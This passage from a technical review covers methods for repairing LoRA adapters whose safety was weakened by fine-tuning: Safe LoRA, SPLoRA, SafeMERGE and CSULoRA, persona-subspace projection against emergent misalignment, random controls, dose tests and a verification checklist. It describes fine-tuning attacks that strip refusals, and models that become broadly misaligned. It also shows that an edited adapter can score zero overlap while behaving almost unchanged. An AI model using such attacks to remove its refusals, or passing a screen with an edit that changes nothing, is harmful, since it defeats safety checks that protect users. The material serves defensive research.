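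SafeMERGE merges selectively, but at the best thresholds it still merged about half of the matrices (28 of 64 in Llama-2, 29 of 64 in Llama-3.1 and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models). Merging only eight already reduced harmfulness substantially. Djuhera and colleagues chose the thresholds and merging weights using the same test questions on which they report results, as earlier papers had done. When they repeated the search for one Llama-3.1 adapter, using 20% of the data for tuning and the other 80% for testing, the results hardly changed.

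They also tried selecting matrices by Euclidean distance. On Llama-3.1, unsafe answers fell only to 17.4% and maths accuracy dropped to 42.1%. Both the untuned model and the plain adapter were far more accurate, so something in the merge itself must have damaged the model. The result is therefore weak evidence about which measure finds harmful updates, though it seems to contradict Ao and colleagues, who found that a standardised distance worked slightly better than the cosine.

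### Shrinking the part outside the subspace

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues edit every matrix, so CSULoRA has no threshold to choose. They split each update into the four blocks described earlier and leave the block inside both of V's subspaces unchanged. They multiply each of the other three blocks by

γ = 1/(1 + λ), where λ = E_block / (E_inside + 0.05E_total)

and E is a squared norm. The formula is the solution to a minimisation problem. The edited update should stay close to the original, but each outside block incurs a penalty of λ times its squared norm. A block that is large relative to the inside block therefore shrinks more. A final singular value decomposition brings the result back to the adapter's original rank.

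In the running example with rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), the inside block has a squared norm of 9 and one outside block has a squared norm of 16. This gives λ = 16/(9 + 1.25), or 1.56, and γ = 0.39. The second row shrinks from (4, 0) to about (1.56, 0), and the norm of the whole update falls from 5 to 3.4. If the entire update lay in one outside block, λ would be 20 and γ would be 1/21, so the method would reduce the update's norm by 95%. The correction is small only when a good part of the update already lies inside both subspaces.

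The test used a larger attack than the previous papers did, with 19,000 harmless instruction-following examples and 1,000 unsafe ones from BeaverTails. The adapters had rank 16 and changed all four attention matrices. The table shows the average score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, and the attack success rate on AdvBench.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Gemma-3-4B-it |
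|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 73.6% / 2.7% | 76.5% / 2.5% |
| Plain adapter | 83.0% / 60.6% | 84.4% / 48.9% |
| Safe LoRA, τ = 0.5 | 80.9% / 62.1% | 85.1% / 4.0% |
| SPLoRA, ten matrices | 81.2% / 52.3% | 86.8% / 50.2% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2% / 1.7% | 85.8% / 1.4% |

CSULoRA was the only one of these methods that worked on both models, though on Llama it kept just 60% of the gain in instruction following. With the same threshold on both models, Safe LoRA almost eliminated successful attacks on Gemma, but on Llama it lost two points of utility without improving safety. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used the default threshold from the released code instead of tuning it for each model, which puts Safe LoRA at a disadvantage. But an operator repairing an unfamiliar adapter would probably not have a tuned threshold either.

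SPLoRA fails here despite its good results on Llama-2. Ten matrices are about 9% of the adapter on Llama-3.2-3B, similar to the share on Llama-2, so the share alone doesn't explain the failure. Training took about 3,750 optimiser steps, compared with roughly 690 for the Llama-2 summaries. Longer training with more unsafe examples may spread the harmful behaviour across so many matrices that deleting a few is no longer enough.

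Attack success here again depends on detecting refusal phrases. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't measure how harmful an answer is. A model that answered harmful requests with nonsense would also count as successfully attacked, so CSULoRA's low rates at least mean that most of its answers contained refusal phrases.

### Is the gain due to direction or size

Every edit described so far except merging shrinks at least part of the adapter. If harmful behaviour disappears once an update is small enough, the reference V may contribute little, and an operator could get the same result by multiplying the update by 0.1. Three controls would distinguish the effect of shrinking the update from the effect of using V.

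The first shrinks each edited update to the same size as its projection but keeps its original direction:

ΔW_control = (‖CΔW‖_F / ‖ΔW‖_F)ΔW

If shrinking the adapter's update restores safety as well as Safe LoRA does, the projection's direction is irrelevant to safety. The comparison has to include utility, because the projection could still be better at preserving the adapter's skill. Ideally, the operator would try several shrinking factors and plot harmfulness against utility. The projection is worth its extra complexity only if it achieves a better trade-off than this curve.

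The second control uses a random subspace. For a true projector, one replaces the k directions from V with k random ones. Safe LoRA's matrix C also stretches some directions more than others, so a fair comparison would randomly rotate C without changing its stretching factors. The rotated matrix may shrink the update by a different amount, so one then scales the result to the norm of CΔW. If the random version works equally well, V's directions have no special connection to safety.

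The third control edits the same number of matrices, chosen at random. It matters most for the mixed-summary results, where projecting 7 of 64 matrices removed most of the harm while preserving the skill. A smaller update could explain that result only if those seven matrices were unusually important to the harmful behaviour. In that case, the cosine test would have been useful even if the projection itself added nothing.

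None of the four papers reports the equal-norm control or the random-subspace control. The closest substitute is the comparison of SRLoRA with SPLoRA, which holds the choice of matrices fixed. Projecting an update works about as well there as removing it, which favours the simpler explanation, at least for the matrices that SPLoRA selects. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of direction from the effect of size, because removing an update changes both.

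Other papers have run the missing controls, but in different experiments. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* found that plain shrinkage restored refusal as well as the projection did. Ponkshe and colleagues found that V's leading directions preserved more of the harm than random ones, though they used full fine-tuning and a true projector. These results make it likely that shrinking the update accounts for most of Safe LoRA's effect when it edits every matrix. It is still unclear whether the cosine is a good way to choose a few matrices to edit.

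CSULoRA would need the same equal-norm control, applied to each matrix. It may have succeeded on both models because it treats the four blocks differently, or because it shrinks all the updates strongly enough, whereas Safe LoRA's threshold left some unchanged. The paper doesn't report how much of each adapter's norm remained.

Shrinkage is a less plausible explanation for SafeMERGE's results. With w = 0.8, a flagged task update loses only 20% of its size, which seems too little to reduce unsafe answers from 28.3% to 8.8%. A better control would add the safety update to the same number of randomly chosen matrices. If that worked equally well, the operator could skip the cosine test and keep the safety adapter. For an accidentally weakened adapter with a skill worth keeping, merging currently has the best evidence of the four methods, if the operator has the resources to train and test a safety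 adapter.

### Emergent misalignment

The results above all concern refusals of harmful requests. Emergent misalignment mainly affects answers to harmless questions, and there is no obvious reason an edit based on V should repair it. Kaczér and colleagues tested Safe LoRA in the August 2025 version of their study of defences. They trained rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, with 6,000 misaligned examples in each dataset. They built V from the base and instruct models and tried several thresholds.

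They report that Safe LoRA did not prevent emergent misalignment, although the models still learned their tasks and gave coherent answers. That learning suggests the projection left much of each adapter in place. A stronger projection might have removed both the misalignment and the adapter's skill, which would again be an effect of size. The result also fits the evidence that a persona direction and a refusal direction capture different kinds of harm, so an operator who flagged an adapter for its persona score shouldn't expect Safe LoRA to fix it.

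The current version of the paper drops Safe LoRA and focuses on defences applied during training. On Qwen2.5-7B, mixing in 5% of carefully selected safe examples reduced emergent misalignment by 94% on average, and adding an "evil" persona vector to the activations during training reduced it by 97%. However, the persona vector cut accuracy after reinforcement learning on maths from 91% to 38%, and penalising departures from the original model's predictions prevented the model from learning arithmetic with redefined operators. The safe examples caused neither problem.

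A company that runs the fine-tuning can add such examples to every job, but a hub that receives finished adapters can add them only if the uploader supplies the training data and the hub retrains the adapter.

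## Checking that removing the component removed the behaviour

Projecting a reference direction out of an adapter always lowers its overlap score, whether or not the model behaves any better. If the columns of U span the reference subspace, the edited update is ΔW − UUᵀΔW. Multiplying it by Uᵀ gives UᵀΔW − UᵀΔW, which is zero for any U, including a random one. In the running example with rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), removing the horizontal output direction leaves (0, 0) and (4, 0). The score falls from 0.6 to 0, yet the update keeps 64% of its squared norm and responds to the same inputs as before. Rescoring the edited adapter can catch a coding mistake, such as projecting the wrong side of a matrix, but checking whether the edit worked requires testing the model's behaviour. Nadaf has done this in the most detail, for emergent misalignment.

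### Removing the subspace from activations

Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice while projecting a persona subspace out of the residual stream. The subspace, derived from contrasting system prompts as described earlier, had up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. During training, Nadaf replaced every vector h at those layers with h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q span the subspace. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the results reflect what the weights had learned.

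After ordinary training, 27.7% of answers were misaligned. With the projection, the rate was 0.0% across 2,100 answers from three training runs. Projecting out a random subspace of the same dimension instead gave a rate of 27.5%. A second pass over the data raised the rate with the projection to only 0.024%, so the projection did not merely delay the misalignment.

However, the model also failed to learn its narrow task. It gave reckless answers to 90.2% of financial questions after ordinary training and to none after training with the projection. This is weaker evidence of lost ability than it seems, because the same alignment score was used to measure both reckless financial answers and broader misalignment, and anything that raises that score everywhere will lower both rates. The answers stayed fluent, but Nadaf did not test general ability or ask the model to write a bad character. The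 projection may have prevented misalignment specifically, or it may have stopped the model from representing careless characters at all.

The random control also doesn't rule out that some of the effect comes from deleting something the model uses heavily. In 5,120 dimensions, a random four-dimensional subspace holds about 0.08% of a typical vector's squared length, and the persona subspace holds much more. Nadaf ruled out one version of this possibility. The persona subspace partly overlaps with a direction for the model's default assistant character, but removing that shared part first still gave a rate of 0.0%.

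A hub usually receives adapters after training has finished, when the same projection had a much smaller effect. When Nadaf applied it to a published misaligned adapter while the model was generating answers, the misalignment rate fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, a reduction of about 36%. A random subspace gave no reduction. The finished adapter may also express its misalignment through other routes, or projection may be a weaker intervention at this stage.

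Drake and Eberstadt provide some independent support. When they removed their own persona direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misalignment fell from 21% to 10%. According to Nadaf's summary of their work, removal in a low-rank run on insecure code reduced misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6% and the model kept its coding skill, so removal doesn't always destroy the narrow skill.

Drake and Eberstadt found that steering activations away from the direction during training raised misalignment from about 24% to 50%, in three training runs. Random directions of matched size did not raise it. Projection sets the component along the direction to zero, whereas steering subtracts a fixed amount, which can make the component strongly negative. They think training then overcompensates. An operator who replaces projection with subtraction to get a stronger effect could therefore make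 the model more misaligned.

### Removing the same subspace from weights

Nadaf next tried to prevent training from making the weights write along the persona subspace, by zeroing the part of B's gradient inside the subspace at every step for the attention output and down matrices. Misalignment barely changed, with 26.6% of answers misaligned with the filter and 26.7% without it, and the model learned its narrow task equally well. These runs trained only these two kinds of matrix, while the activation experiment trained all seven, so each experiment should be compared with its own control.

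Training with the opposite filter, which kept only the part of the gradient inside the subspace, still produced 11.5% misaligned answers. So an adapter can learn some of the behaviour through updates along these directions, but it can also learn the behaviour without them.

Editing finished adapters was no more effective. Nadaf combined the subspaces from the three layers into a single 12-dimensional subspace, then took three published adapters and subtracted the part of each update that lay in it. That part was the 0.3% of the update mentioned earlier. If this figure is a share of the squared norm, it is barely above chance, since a random 12-dimensional subspace would contain 12/5120, or 0.23%.

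The three adapters had raised the model's log-probability preference for misaligned over aligned answers by about 30 nats. Subtracting the persona-subspace component from their writing matrices lowered that preference by 0.03 to 0.15 nats, at most 0.5% of the rise. In two of the three adapters, the edit weakened the narrow task more than the broad misalignment. The edited matrices would score exactly zero on the persona subspace, but the adapters would behave almost as they did before.

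### Why the readable direction can be the wrong one to edit

Researchers find a persona direction by reading activations at one layer, after the earlier layers have contributed to them. An adapter can change an earlier layer's output in a quite different direction, and the layers in between can turn that change into the persona direction.

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the persona direction, read at a later layer, is û = (1, 0). An adapter in an early layer writes b = (0, 1). A middle layer then adds a copy of the second coordinate to the first, so the change is (1, 1) when it reaches the later layer. Projecting û out of the adapter's weights has no effect, because b is perpendicular to û. Projecting û out of the later activations removes the persona component, reducing the change from (1, 1) to (0, 1).

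For small changes, the matrix J of derivatives describes how a change at the early layer affects the stream at the later one. The change along û is

ûᵀJb = (Jᵀû)ᵀb

so the direction to compare with the adapter's output is Jᵀû instead of û. In the example, J has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which makes Jᵀû equal to (1, 1). Its inner product with b is 1, whereas the inner product of û with b is 0.

Earlier work by Soligo and colleagues on a rank-one adapter, which Nadaf summarises, is consistent with this. The cosine between the adapter's output direction and the misalignment direction in activations was only 0.04, but by layer 40 the downstream changes associated with the two had a cosine of 0.42. Removing the misalignment direction from the adapter's own update lowered misalignment from 17% to 13%, so the direct overlap still had a small effect.

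A screener could estimate the better reference by running the model on a prompt and computing the gradient of the later activation's component along û with respect to each weight matrix. This takes one backward pass per prompt. The gradient varies between prompts because the layers are nonlinear, so the screener would have to average the gradients or keep several. Nadaf proposes this measurement but did not make it, and it is the most obvious missing experiment for anyone who wants to screen weights with a direction found in activations.

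Filtering gradients can work when the direction to remove comes from the weights. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, train an adapter once and take the leading output direction u and input direction v of each weight update. They then discard the adapter and retrain from the start, replacing each gradient g with g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ. This eliminated misalignment in a 32B model trained on insecure code, while keeping 98% of the first adapter's task performance. In a 1.5B model trained on bad medical advice, it cut misalignment to about a fifth.

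The method assumes that the unwanted trait is the strongest single pattern in the update. In a harmless adapter, that pattern could be the intended skill, so Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the leading directions before deciding whether to block them. The method also requires the training data, which a hub rarely has.

### Constraining the write core

Nadaf also tested the "write core", the eight output directions that the three published adapters used heavily in their attention output and down matrices. An unconstrained adapter trained on the risky financial advice had 17.1% of the squared norm of its B factors in this core, compared with 0.16% expected by chance. A second adapter, trained with the core removed from B's gradient at every step, had 0.08%. Measuring this share was necessary because the optimiser rescales each coordinate separately, so filtering the gradient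 doesn't guarantee a filtered update.

Overlap with the core fell by a factor of about 200, but behaviour hardly changed. The preference for misaligned answers dropped by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 when Nadaf constrained a random core. The share of misaligned answers fell from 22.6% to 20.9%, with 700 answers from each model. This difference is smaller than its standard error, which is about 2.2 percentage points even if we treat every answer as independent. Nadaf did not grade the answers from the random-core model.

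The constraint also had a clear drawback. In a separate test, with tasks such as villain dialogue and explanations of malware, the model's preference for writing a capable bad character over refusing fell from 9.3 to 3.5 nats. The random constraint left it at 9.6. Both measures count harmful-sounding text as the positive answer, so the constraint may simply make the model less willing to write such text in any context. Nadaf ran only one strength of the constraint, with one random seed. A weaker constraint might have reduced misalignment without lowering this preference, or shown that the two always fall together.

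The small effect doesn't prove that the write core is irrelevant to finished adapters. An adapter blocked from using one set of directions during training can learn to use others, but an adapter edited after training can't adjust. Nadaf never edited the core after training. All the edits to finished weights used directions taken from activations, and all the experiments come from one researcher and one 14B model. They show that behaviour can stay nearly unchanged even when overlap is zero, so the score can't prove repair, but they don't show that weight editing fails in general.

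### Testing with increasing doses

An edited model might behave well on ordinary prompts and still be easy to push back into misalignment. Nadaf tests for this by adding the persona direction to the activations in increasing amounts. At each of the three layers, the activation h becomes h + αsû, where s is the median length of the residual vector at that layer and α is the dose. A dose of 0.3 adds a vector 30% as long as a typical activation.

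In the original chat model, the share of misaligned answers rose steadily with the dose:

| Dose α | Persona direction | Random vector of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 0.0% |

At a dose of 0.5, only 4.7% of answers were still coherent, so higher doses are of no use for the test.

Nadaf then removed the 12-dimensional persona subspace from the output sides of six matrices in the chat model, the attention output and down matrices in layers 18, 24 and 30. If this had removed the disposition, bringing it back should have taken a larger dose than in the original model. The test used 75 questions, and misalignment counted as having returned when a model's preference for misaligned answers rose 4 nats above its own starting point. Both the edited and the original model reached this threshold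 at a dose of 0.15, and the preference rose about 21% faster with dose in the edited model. A random direction never raised the preference to the threshold.

When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of their squared length lay inside the subspace that the edit had cleared. Nadaf concludes that the edit at most suppressed the disposition.

The conclusion is reasonable, but this edit had little chance of passing. It prevents six matrices from writing along the persona directions, but the dose test adds the direction straight to the residual stream, where the unedited later layers read it as before. Dozens of matrices in other layers can also still write along those directions, which is probably why the directions reappeared in the activations. Nadaf notes that the 97% figure describes what can be read from activations and does not mean that the removed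 components returned to the weights.

The edited model had also never been fine-tuned, and Nadaf measured only preferences between fixed answers in this test, without grading any generated text. An operator repairing an adapter needs to compare it with the chat model instead, because the best possible repair restores the chat model's behaviour. The chat model also becomes misaligned at a high enough dose, so a repaired adapter should pass if its curve matches the chat model's. If it produced 5% misaligned answers at a dose of 0.10, where the chat model produced none, the edit would have left some of the adapter's effect in place.

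The threshold also has to change for this purpose. The operator should compare the models' actual rates or preferences, because measuring each model's rise from its own starting point would hide that one of them was already misaligned at dose zero.

A behaviour may survive the deletion of a component it depended on, which is another reason to test several doses. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer in Chinchilla 7B, another attention layer increased its effect and partly compensated. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that such compensation can make a deleted component look less important than it was. Removing a quarter, half and then all of the component shows how the behaviour changes with the amount removed.

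### A verification list

These experiments suggest four checks for an edited adapter.

1. *Behaviour before and after.* The operator gives the same prompts to the chat model, the original adapter and the edited adapter, including both harmful requests and open questions. If none of 400 independent answers is misaligned, the true rate is probably below about 0.75%. Fifty answers to each of eight questions support a weaker conclusion, because answers to the same question tend to agree. Some prompts should resemble the training data or include its system prompt. Dubiński and colleagues (2026), whose work Nadaf summarises, found that three common mitigations left misalignment that particular contexts could still trigger.

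2. *A matched random edit.* The operator repeats the edit with random directions, matched in number and norm as in the controls for Safe LoRA, and uses several random draws. For an edit to activations, the random subspace should also carry a similar share of the activations' squared length, which Nadaf's did not.

3. *The dose test.* The operator adds the persona direction to the same three models at several doses and compares their curves. A random direction of equal length shows how much of the response any disturbance would cause. For an adapter that weakens refusals, one would subtract the refusal direction instead and count how many harmful requests each model answers.

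4. *Task performance.* The measure must not depend on the alignment score. For a maths adapter it could be accuracy on held-out problems, along with a general benchmark to detect wider damage.

The dose test can be run with little compute. With 75 questions, two fixed answers to each, five doses and three models, the operator scores 2,250 answers and generates none. Preferences between fixed answers can miss changes in what a model writes, so it makes sense to use them to find the doses where the models differ, then generate and grade answers only at those doses.
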